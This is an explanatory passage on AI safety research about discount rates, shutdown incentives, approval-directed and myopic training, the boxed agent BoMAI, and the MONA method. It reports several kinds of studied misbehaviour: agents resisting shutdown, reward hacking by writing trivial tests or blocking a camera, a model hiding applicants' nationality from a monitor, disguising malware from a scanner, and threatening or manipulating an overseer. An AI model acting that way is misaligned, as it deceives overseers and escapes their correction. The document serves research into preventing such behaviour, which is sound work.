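Differences in POWER don't shrink in this way when the agent can't reverse the move. In the robot's world, the hallway has a POWER of 2/3 and "off" has 1/2 at every discount rate. In undiscounted units, this gap is worth an average of 1.5 steps of maximum reward at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. A move to a neighbouring cell changes the value of the agent's future by at most one such step, because the agent can move back. A higher discount rate therefore strengthens the incentive to avoid shutdown far more than the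 incentive to occupy a good position that the agent could reach later.

### More power is not always the better choice

Even with the discount rate fixed, the action that leads to more POWER may be best for only a minority of goals. An example is the student who chooses between college, which leads to two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third career or to college later. If the careers have uniform random rewards and the schools themselves give no reward, college has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ, and trade school has 1/2 + γ²/4. Trade school has more POWER when γ is above about 0.82, and its POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

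College is nevertheless the better first choice for two thirds of goals, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1 and in both limits, because for those goals trade school is only a detour. (If the schools' own rewards are random as well, some patient students take the detour because they like trade school, and the split in the limit as γ approaches 1 becomes even.)

At low discount rates, the two measures can also rank actions differently when high rewards are more common than low ones. Turner gives a case at γ = 0.12 where the action that leads to less POWER is more often optimal. The same happens in the robot's world if it has two corridor states and two rooms, and the chance of a reward below x is x². The corridor has more POWER than "off", but switching off is better for about 51% of reward functions. With this distribution, the median reward is slightly above the mean. Switching off collects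 one state's reward forever, while leaving combines rewards from several states, which pulls the total towards the mean. At γ = 0.12, the benefit of choosing between rooms is discounted too heavily to make up the difference.

Turner expects that seeking POWER is often the more likely choice for an optimal agent, but notes that no rule based only on the diagram of states and moves can identify every case where it is.

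## How a short-sighted agent can be paid to act far-sightedly

A low discount rate limits how far ahead an agent looks, but a designer can still make the agent act like a patient one by including the value of future outcomes in its immediate reward. For example, a gardener who cares only about this month's wages will still plant walnut trees if the employer pays this month for each one, based on the nuts it should bear in twenty years.

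### Moving the future into the reward

The robot in the earlier example, whose best action changes at γ = 0.6, gets a reward of 0.6 per step in "off", 1 in the workshop and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, "off" is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total, the workshop is worth 10, and the hallway is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Those totals can also serve as the rewards of a greedy robot. At the dock it compares 6 for "off" with 9 for the hallway, so it goes to the hallway. There it compares 10 for the workshop with 0 for the garden and enters the workshop. It behaves exactly like the patient robot, although it gives no weight to anything beyond the next step.

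Turner proves that this works in any finite MDP. Let V(s) be the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s, given a reward function R and a discount rate γ. V satisfies the equation

V(s) = R(s) + γ · (best expected V of the next state),

where "best" means the highest figure that any action gives. A policy is optimal exactly when it always picks an action that reaches this highest figure. R and γ therefore affect the choice of action only through V, and any other reward function that produces the same V at another discount rate γ′ has the same optimal policies. To find that reward function, replace γ with γ′ and solve for the reward:

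R′(s) = V(s) − γ′ · (best expected V of the next state).

V now satisfies the equation for R′ at γ′. When γ′ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so V is also the optimal value function for R′. At γ′ = 0, the second term disappears and the new reward is V.

Combining the two equations gives a more intuitive form:

R′(s) = R(s) + (γ − γ′) · (best expected V of the next state).

The new reward is the old one plus a bonus for high expected future reward, and the bonus grows with the gap between the two discount rates. The table lists the rewards that make a less patient robot act as the original robot does at γ = 0.9.

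| State | Original reward | Reward for a greedy robot | Reward for a robot with γ′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Hallway | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Workshop | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | 0.6 | 6 | 3 |

The last column can be checked at γ′ = 0.5, where "off" is worth 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6 and the workshop is worth 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10. The hallway is then worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which is more than "off", so the robot leaves. With the original rewards and γ = 0.5, "off" would have been worth 1.2 and the hallway 1, so the robot would have switched itself off.

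The method can also make a far-sighted agent act short-sightedly. To make a robot with γ′ = 0.9 act as the original robot does at γ = 0.5, the designer sets the rewards to −0.8 for the hallway, 0.12 for "off" and 0.2 for the workshop. The negative reward lowers the hallway's value to 1, while "off" is worth 1.2, so the robot prefers "off".

### The two ends of the range

Ties are a small complication at γ′ = 0. If the original discount rate is exactly 0.6, "off" and the hallway are both worth 1.5, so either choice is optimal. A greedy robot with these values as rewards faces the same tie. But in the greedy limit, later rewards break ties, and the workshop's 2.5 is more than another 1.5 in "off", so the robot always leaves. Turner's Proposition F.18 therefore shows only that every policy optimal for the new reward was also optimal for the old one. For almost all reward functions, the two sets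 of optimal policies are the same.

Theorem F.21 in Turner's dissertation is wrong at the upper limit, γ′ = 1. It states that any set of policies that is optimal at one discount rate is also optimal, for some reward function, at every other rate, including both limits. Yet the dissertation also lists extending the formula to γ′ = 1 as an open question.

A designer can choose rewards that make a greedy agent do whatever a patient agent would do, but cannot always make an extremely patient agent copy a greedy one. Suppose the robot has a second dock that opens directly onto the workshop and "off". With rewards of 9 for the hallway, 6 for "off", 5 for the workshop and 0 for the garden, a greedy robot leaves the first dock for the hallway but switches itself off at the second. A robot with γ close to 1 switches itself off at the second dock only if "off" gives more reward per step than the workshop.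 In the long run, that difference outweighs any single reward in the hallway, so the robot also switches itself off at the first dock.

### Who supplies the foresight

Someone must solve the long-term problem before they can write down V. The greedy robot therefore acts only as far-sightedly as the discount rate used to calculate its rewards allows. If a designer calculates them at γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, "off" gets 1.2 and the hallway gets 1, so the robot switches itself off.

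Human feedback may contain this kind of foresight without anyone planning it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. Researchers usually assume that people compare only the reward earned within each stretch. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what happens if people instead judge how good the decisions were. The algorithm then learns something close to the *optimal advantage function*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available.

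For the robot at the dock with γ = 0.9, leaving has an advantage of 0 and switching off has an advantage of 0.9 × (6 − 9) = −2.7. A greedy agent that maximises the advantage function acts optimally for the long term. So setting γ to 0 and training on human judgements does not necessarily produce an agent that ignores the future.

### Why this does not contradict the counting results

When rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution and the environment is deterministic, no action is more likely than another to be optimal in the greedy limit. This is compatible with a method that makes a greedy robot act like a patient one, because the two results involve different ways of choosing the rewards.

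Suppose a designer draws the original rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, computes V at γ = 0.9 and uses it to set a greedy robot's rewards. In the two-room world, the robot leaves for (3 + 0.9)/6, or 65%, of the original reward functions, just as the patient robot does. With ten rooms, it leaves for 87% of them. If the designer instead draws the greedy robot's rewards directly, it leaves for 50% of the reward functions in both worlds.

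Payments calculated from long-term values are special because of how the designer obtains them. Any five numbers are the optimal values of *some* reward function, but often a strange one. For example, swapping two payments in the table would give "off" 9 and the hallway 6. For those to be optimal values at γ = 0.9, the hallway's original reward would have to be 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3, well outside the range from 0 to 1. A designer estimating each state's long-term value, with rewards between 0 and 1, would never arrive at the swapped version, but a count over all versions of the payments gives it the same weight as the first one.

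The absence of a general tendency at γ = 0 is therefore little reassurance if the agent's rewards come from someone's forecasts. However, the transfer result does not show that such an agent will resist shutdown. If an overseer estimates the long-term value of "off" at 9.5 and that of the hallway at 9, the robot will switch itself off.

### Approval in place of outcomes

Some researchers want to put human foresight into the reward deliberately. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* years before the main debate. In the version described in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks whichever action its human operator would consider best on reflection. With a goal-directed agent, by contrast, the designer specifies what counts as a good outcome and the agent finds a way to achieve it.

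In chess, a goal-directed program plays moves that win, even if its operator cannot see why they are good. An approval-directed program plays the moves it expects its operator to rate highly, so its play is limited by the operator's judgement as well as its own ability. But its failures are milder. If a bored operator rates moves carelessly, the program plays carelessly, and the operator can notice and correct it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error, because a correction would stop it from achieving that goal. The proposal also lets ability increase gradually, with people using today's agents to help them judge more capable ones.

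Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) later turned the same division of labour into a training method. The agent optimises one step at a time, and the overseer plans ahead when deciding what to approve.

Critics replied that approval and long-term reward are mathematically interchangeable. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. Then a patient agent with the reward

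R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · (best expected approval available in the next state)

has the same optimal policies as a greedy agent that maximises M. This is the transfer result again, with rewards attached to actions instead of states. (The change matters. If two corridors both lead to the workshop and the garden, no reward based only on states can make the robot strictly prefer the workshop from one corridor and the garden from the other. Approval of actions can.)

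The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't show whether approval is dangerous. That depends on how people actually give approval. Every fixed way of scoring actions has an equivalent long-term reward function, even a table of random numbers. If an overseer approves only of the off switch, a patient agent with the equivalent reward switches itself off.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning

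Between 2019 and 2021, alignment researchers argued about whether short-sighted, or *myopic*, training could make AI systems safer. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) starts by observing that much ordinary machine learning is already myopic. Suppose a network learns to answer questions one at a time, and a slightly worse answer on Monday would make Tuesday's question much easier. Training penalises the parts of the network that produced the worse answer on Monday and credits the parts that answered well on Tuesday. Parts that benefit from the easier question without having contributed to Monday's worse answer do best, so the manipulation tends to die out. Reinforcement learning differs because it credits earlier actions for later rewards. Even there, Demski describes discounting as a soft boundary between episodes, since it makes events far enough in the future count for almost nothing.

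Wei Dai objected that a network might still manipulate its current score. If training produced a system with goals of its own, one of them could be to have a low number in the memory location that stores its error. Such a system would give good answers until it was capable enough to take over the computer and overwrite the number. One reply was that training would favour simpler goals, since this one requires a detailed model of the machine on which the system runs. Dai answered that with enough computing power and varied enough data, the simpler goals would score worse, so continued training might eventually find the dangerous one. Crediting only the current answer doesn't remove this risk, because the manipulation improves the current score immediately.

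Deception was the main reason for interest in myopia. A deceptive system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later, which means giving up something now for a later gain. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point now and costs it 10 points in the next episode. An agent with γ below 0.1 should press it. Xu and Hubinger want agents that always do, and they give several reasons why even an agent with γ = 0 might refrain:

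- It may reason that its earlier and later selves think alike. If they all press, each ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, and if none do, each gets 0.
- It may be unsure when it exists. If pressing instead costs every agent after step 1,000 ten points, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of them should leave the button alone.
- Its momentary goal may simply be not to press the button.

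The last case is another form of the transfer result. Every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. Xu and Hubinger think training is unlikely to produce the most worrying of these goals, because they are more complicated than most training objectives.

The button is also a poor test of whether an agent plans ahead if the reward already accounts for later episodes. An overseer who discounts the next episode by γ = 0.9 would score pressing at 1 − 9 = −8. A greedy agent trained on that score would not press the button, and an observer could not tell it apart from an agent that does its own planning.

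Both sides largely accepted that myopic training need not produce myopic reasoning. If the overseer scores each action by its long-term value, the agent has to predict that value, and the obvious way to do so is to reason about long-term consequences. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) similarly treats both long episodes and short episodes aimed at inducing long-term optimisation as ways of training a model to pursue long-term goals. In a five-minute episode, for example, a system might write a business plan and be scored on how the company would be doing in five years.

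### The price of judging in advance

If myopic training does not guarantee myopic reasoning, its benefits have to come from elsewhere, and it makes the overseer's job harder. When an agent sends an email, an overseer who rewards outcomes can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and the training algorithm will credit the email. An overseer who gives approval must judge the email before anyone has answered it. The difference in difficulty is even greater in the board game Go, where anyone can check who won, but only a very strong player can rate each move.

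The overseer could wait to see how everything turns out and then rate each action separately. This recovers the missing information but also brings back much of the danger. If ten actions together trick the overseer into thinking the result is wonderful, the overseer will rate all ten highly, and training will reinforce the whole plan.

Critics also argued that an overseer can be manipulated even when it judges actions in advance. Xu and Hubinger adapt an example from Richard Ngo, who saw no clear safety benefit in myopic training. An agent writes a novel that contains pro-AI propaganda. In Ngo's version, the agent writes one paragraph at a time, so no single output is long enough to persuade anyone. Xu and Hubinger argue that the overseer has to predict the rest of the book to judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the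 propaganda, it may persuade the overseer, who then gives the first paragraph a higher score.

Xu and Hubinger suggest "decoupling" the overseer's judgement from the action, for example by keeping the persuasive text away from the overseer. They acknowledge that an overseer who knows less about the text is worse at predicting its effects, and that one who rejects anything unclear will allow only actions with obvious, immediate benefits. Ngo thought there was no good compromise between shielding the overseer and keeping them informed. Training an agent to build a rocket this way requires an overseer who can foresee which nuts and bolts it will need months later, and Ngo doubted that anyone could predict engineering in that detail without also being able to reproduce a persuasive argument.

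Hubinger's answer was to use imitation instead of approval. The training process compares the agent's answer with the one the overseer would have given, and nobody scores the consequences of the agent's answer. A myopic imitator has no reason to give a person an overly simple plan just to make the person's next steps easier to imitate. But an imitator can do no better than the overseer it copies, so this approach needs a very capable overseer. A common candidate was HCH, an imaginary person who can consult many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies.

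The argument resumed in November 2021 with Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). In the discussion, Hubinger agreed that HCH was probably not capable enough and hoped to find a more powerful objective that was still myopic. Opponents doubted that one exists. They argued that if a problem can be solved only by planning far ahead, some part of the system has to plan far ahead, and that a close enough imitation of a dangerous planner would also be dangerous.

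### Whose optimisation is safer

The best argument for approval is that it doesn't train the robot to seek out faults the overseer doesn't know about. Suppose that "off" now gives a reward of 0.95 per step. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 9.5 and the hallway 9, so the robot should switch off. But an unknown fault in the garden makes the recorded reward there 100 per step. A patient robot that learns from recorded rewards values the garden at 1,000 and the hallway at 900, so it avoids the off switch in order to exploit the fault. A greedy robot trained on the overseer's forecasts compares 9.5 with 9 and switches itself off. It would enter the garden if it were already in the hallway and the fault also affected its own score, but it does not set out to get there.

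The transfer result assumes that the payments are fixed and correctly calculated, so it does not cover a reward containing a mistake that the overseer has not foreseen. In that case, the two kinds of training can have different results. Critics accepted this but doubted that it mattered much in practice. They argued that, with basic precautions, an agent would be unlikely to find such a mistake by chance during training, and that an agent that went looking for one would already have dangerous aims.

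Defenders of approval thought that the advantage was more general. In a well-known case, a program that earned points in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. A person rating each steering move would not have approved. Critics answered that a person handing out rewards could have penalised the circling just as easily, so the benefit came from having someone watch. They also argued that an overseer who approved of whatever seemed likely to produce the most berries, for example, would approve of gaining control of more land, because more land produces more berries. Defenders replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over would disapprove, regardless of the effect on the harvest.

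The debate left two disagreements unresolved. The first was whether approval contains information that a reward for outcomes lacks. Defenders believed it does, because people often judge actions by habit and principle without first estimating the results. Critics believed that for new and difficult tasks, an overseer can only predict the outcome and rate that, which makes approval a less accurate version of an outcome reward. The second was whether the overseer would be more capable than the agent. Defenders expected it would be, with help from other AI systems. If they are right, human foresight is a real safeguard, because an agent that doesn't optimise over outcomes has less reason to search for the overseer's mistakes. If the agent is more capable, the overseer's forecasts are either too poor to train it well or depend on what the agent chooses to reveal.

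## Choosing and testing a short-sighted training method

A developer who wants a short-sighted agent can lower γ, end training episodes sooner, reward each step based on someone's judgement of it instead of its results, or let the agent plan freely inside a sealed episode. These methods remove different incentives, and the differences become clear when the reward is faulty.

The robot has its usual rewards of 0.6 per step in "off", 1 in the workshop and 0 in the hallway. The designer wants it to go to the workshop, but a faulty sensor records a reward of 100 per step in the garden. The robot heads for the garden whenever 100γ is more than 0.6, or γ is above 0.006. Choosing the workshop over "off" requires a γ above 0.6, so every discount rate high enough for the useful job is also high enough for the exploit. At any γ above 0, the agent will pursue an exploit with a large enough reward.

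Ending the episode early, by contrast, removes later rewards completely. If training counts only the first step after the robot's choice, the robot switches itself off. If it counts two steps, the garden is worth 100 and "off" is worth 1.2, so the robot exploits the fault. Training would have to count three steps for the workshop to be worth more than "off", so again no setting prevents the exploit and still allows the job.

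Training only on an overseer's forecasts avoids the exploit, as in the earlier example of a faulty garden, and still sends the robot to the workshop. But if the designer adds the recorded reward to the forecasts, the robot exploits the fault once it reaches the hallway.

A sealed episode would not help here, since the garden is inside the world that the episode covers. Sealing protects only what is outside.

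| Method | Incentive it removes | What it leaves in place | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower γ | Weak incentives to prepare for distant rewards | Any later exploit that pays enough | The agent passes up slow but worthwhile plans |
| Shorter episodes | All reward after the cut-off | Exploits that pay off before the cut-off | The agent cannot learn tasks longer than an episode |
| Judging each step | Reward for setting up later steps | Exploits within one step, and misleading the overseer | The agent misses good plans that the overseer does not understand |
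| Sealed episode | Reward for changing the outside world | Influence over the operator and anything else inside | The agent cannot act or test its ideas outside |

Engineers also shorten horizons for statistical reasons. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) treats the choice of γ as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low γ leaves out later rewards, but also much of the noise in estimating them. The results favour shorter horizons especially when the agent can observe only part of its environment.

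This problem differs from *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues point out that reward hacking can happen even when an agent generalises perfectly from its training data. A low γ in a system's code is weak evidence that anyone chose it as a safeguard, because an engineer may have lowered it when data was scarce. That engineer would also have a reason to raise it when more data arrives.

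### Sealing the agent in for one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

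BoMAI maximises the undiscounted sum of an episode's rewards, so it is not short-sighted within the episode. It has no use for power over the outside world because its objective counts only rewards from the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has already given all of those rewards.

This argument has two gaps. First, until the agent learns how its situation works, it may have false beliefs about what outside power could achieve. Second, the computer stores the rewards in memory, which someone could alter later. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), an extended version of the work, considers an agent that wonders whether it could trick the operator into starting a process that changes the stored rewards after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with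 the memory, the rewards the operator gave and the rewards the computer stores have always matched, so the agent cannot learn from experience which of them it should maximise.

The proposed solution is to make the agent prefer models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world while the door is closed should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens. If this holds for all sufficiently accurate models, a severe enough penalty on memory will very likely lead the agent to eventually settle on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

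The evidence for that assumption is preliminary. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that people tended to use wider networks for larger environments, from 20 units for a task with 2 state variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But these are different tasks, and a closer test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. They had not found data for that comparison.

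BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn enough from them. The chance of the mentor taking over falls towards zero over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Neither this result nor the safety result covers the agent's early behaviour. Nobody could build BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives.

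The operator is also exposed to whatever the agent writes. BoMAI earns reward for convincing answers, which need not be correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, for example by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal. They are more concerned that the agent might threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But people would build such an agent to use its answers, and acting on an answer lets the agent affect the outside world.

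### How MONA assigns credit

MONA does not require a locked room. Farquhar and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 as a way to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, where the agent must combine at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. In a typical case, the agent interferes with a measurement and later benefits from the false reading.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with all the rewards that follow:

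rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA credits it with

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the agent's action leads to. For a language model, training then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, and the training program records each step.
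2. The overseer, or a model acting as the overseer, scores each step.
3. The program splits the recording into separate one-step episodes and gives each one its own reward plus approval.
4. A standard update makes the high-scoring actions more likely, as if each step had been a complete task.
5. The updated agent attempts more tasks, and the process repeats.

Suppose an agent can begin a task by preparing honestly, which the overseer scores at 0.8, or by rigging a later measurement, which the overseer scores at 0.7 because it looks slightly odd. At the second step, the agent receives 1 if it prepared honestly and 10 if it rigged the measurement. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the rigging with 10.7 and the honest preparation with 1.8. MONA credits the rigging with 0.7 and the honest preparation with 0.8, so the agent learns to prepare honestly even though the overseer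 never discovers what the rigging is for.

Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about incentives. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas one trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent can therefore still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current step.

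How well a MONA agent performs depends on the overseer's approval scores. If the scores equal the true long-term values under the best policy, the agent's policy is optimal, which is a case of the transfer result. If they equal the values that an expert would achieve by taking over after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It may do better because it picks the best available action at each step rather than copying the expert's choice, as an imitator would.

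The agent would probably still miss some excellent plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer who shared their view would have given the move a low score.

MONA is short-sighted across steps but not within them, so step size matters. In the language-model experiments, a step was one complete response of up to 4,096 tokens, and training optimised the whole response together. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and much smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm.

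### Three test environments

Two of the three tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In both tests, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the *test-driven development* task, the model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A separate copy of Flash scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for thoroughness. The model then wrote the code, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Flash was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad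 programmer to leave room for improvement.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's solution sorted the list. The first model earned more recorded reward, but the MONA model did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

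MONA removed the benefit of writing trivial tests but did not reward thorough ones, because thoroughness was not part of the approval score. The model presumably wrote reasonable tests because it already tended to, so a model without that tendency might need an overseer who also scores test coverage.

In the *loan application* task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

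Over five runs, MONA scored close to 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because it learned to convey nationality in its summaries without the monitor detecting it. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The score of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both models, so a developer who relied on the monitor would not have seen a difference between them.

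The third environment, *Camera Dropbox*, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so the reward for the second box would offset 100 extra steps. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera earns more reward whenever the agent has time to push in both boxes.

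The overseer's approval came from the long-term values of a policy that did the job properly, and the researchers added random errors to simulate a less reliable overseer. They also varied the agent's optimisation horizon from one step (MONA) to the whole episode (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

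With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even when the errors were large, there was a horizon at which it performed well without cheating. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it cheated less than it did with very inaccurate approval.

In another version, the agent had to use two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the cheat required, the further ahead the agent could optimise without learning to cheat. This finding is difficult to use when choosing how far ahead an agent should optimise, because a developer does not know how many steps an undiscovered cheat would take.

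Another experiment tested whether MONA merely keeps an agent from discovering the cheat. Training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task properly. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, at least in this small world.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction in which two agents could earn more by agreeing in advance who would win. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning explored such agreements but never settled on them, so there was no cheating for MONA to prevent. The three main tests therefore show what MONA does when ordinary training reliably produces a multi-step cheat, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

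### What approval may depend on

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task to test what happens when approval depends on the outcome instead. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval score. Training still optimised only one step at a time, and the agent no longer had any reason to help its own later self. But it learned to influence the fixed copy instead, and nationality affected the decisions again.

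They rank the ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and scores the action by how much it would help.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.
3. The overseer relies on a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
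4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in the real environment, and the result determines the score.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The third method can fail even though nobody observes the outcome. Traders betting on loan decisions might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict that it will earn a high reward. The overseer would see only the prediction and approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues do not rule out prediction markets, but the protection fails if the overseer cannot understand the reasons behind a forecast.

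They also warn that a MONA agent will usually earn less recorded reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which directly maximises that reward. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems. They recommended better monitoring first, since developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it caused serious harm. That advice does not apply to systems whose developers cannot do this.

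They made an exception for developers who cannot accept even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to find them. Suppose an agent whose job is to make money starts sending malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If the developer uses ordinary reinforcement learning and penalizes the agent for the scanner's warnings, the agent may learn to disguise the software rather than stop sending it. Under MONA, disguising the software would not increase the overseer's approval, so the agent has no incentive to learn how.

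### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

In Camera Dropbox, the overseer's scores came from a policy that already did the job perfectly. In March 2026, Heath repackaged the public code and tried approval from simple learned models instead (*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*).

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with learned approval (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
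| Cheating | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

Heath calculated the first two columns from results that the original team had released, not from new training runs, so they confirm the published contrast but do not independently reproduce it.

For the third column, Heath trained one model to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the cheat. The approval score was the difference between the two predictions. The best run used 512 examples to train these models and 1,536 steps to train the agent, compared with about a million steps in the original work. Heath ran most configurations only once.

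The absence of cheating in that run is weak evidence of safety. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, and longer training might make it either more competent or more dishonest. The method also needs labelled examples of the cheat, which an overseer who cannot recognise cheating would not have. Heath left approval based on simulated outcomes for future work, so these results do not show whether learned approval becomes less safe as it depends more on what the agent achieves.

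### How a short-sighted method can fail

Even when γ is 0 and the reward includes no foresight, other parts of the training system may favour agents that prepare for the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current and previous choices.

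| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only when γ is above 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0 should always defect. If such an agent learns to cooperate, something in the training system is favouring long-term results.

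A basic learning algorithm with γ = 0 passed the test almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents that always cooperate average a reward of 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for agents that always defect, so this selection can favour cooperation even though each copy learns only from immediate rewards. Large populations often failed the test, and more frequent selection made failure more likely.

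Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without selection. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. The agent learned about defecting mostly when it had also defected on the previous step, and about cooperating mostly when it had previously cooperated. It therefore often compared a reward of −0.5 for defecting with 0 for cooperating, and in the failed runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

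Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the agents between copies of the environment after every step, so that one agent's cooperation benefits the next agent to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most of the small tests, but it stayed as high as 20% with ten agents and very frequent selection.

The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the articles users saw changed their interests and their loyalty to the service. Adding population-based training made the recommender learn faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained with it caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

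In the MONA loan task with the fixed copy of the model, the long-term incentive returned through the approval score, even though training used a one-step horizon and no selection among agents. With a horizon of a few steps, rewards beyond the horizon can also influence training. If training counts the next two steps, the reward at step three affects how the agent learns to act at step two, which affects the value of its action at step one. Farquhar and colleagues think this effect is hard to predict but probably less dangerous than optimising over the whole task.

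Even a fully myopic agent can start a multi-step cheat by accident if the first step scores well. It then has to look only one step ahead to complete the cheat. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than an agent finding the cheat by planning, but because it is possible, they can't prove that MONA rules out multi-step cheating.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent could also still acquire goals of its own that outlast an episode, even with short-sighted training.

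### What to inspect in a training setup

A developer can check most of these problems directly:

- **Step size.** Measure a step in tokens, actions and real time, and work out the most harm the agent could do in one. If the overseer can't judge a whole step accurately, make the steps smaller.
- **Credit for early actions.** Take a recorded attempt, change a reward near the end and recalculate the training signal for the first action. With a one-step method, that signal should not change. If it does, look for a value estimate that covers several steps.
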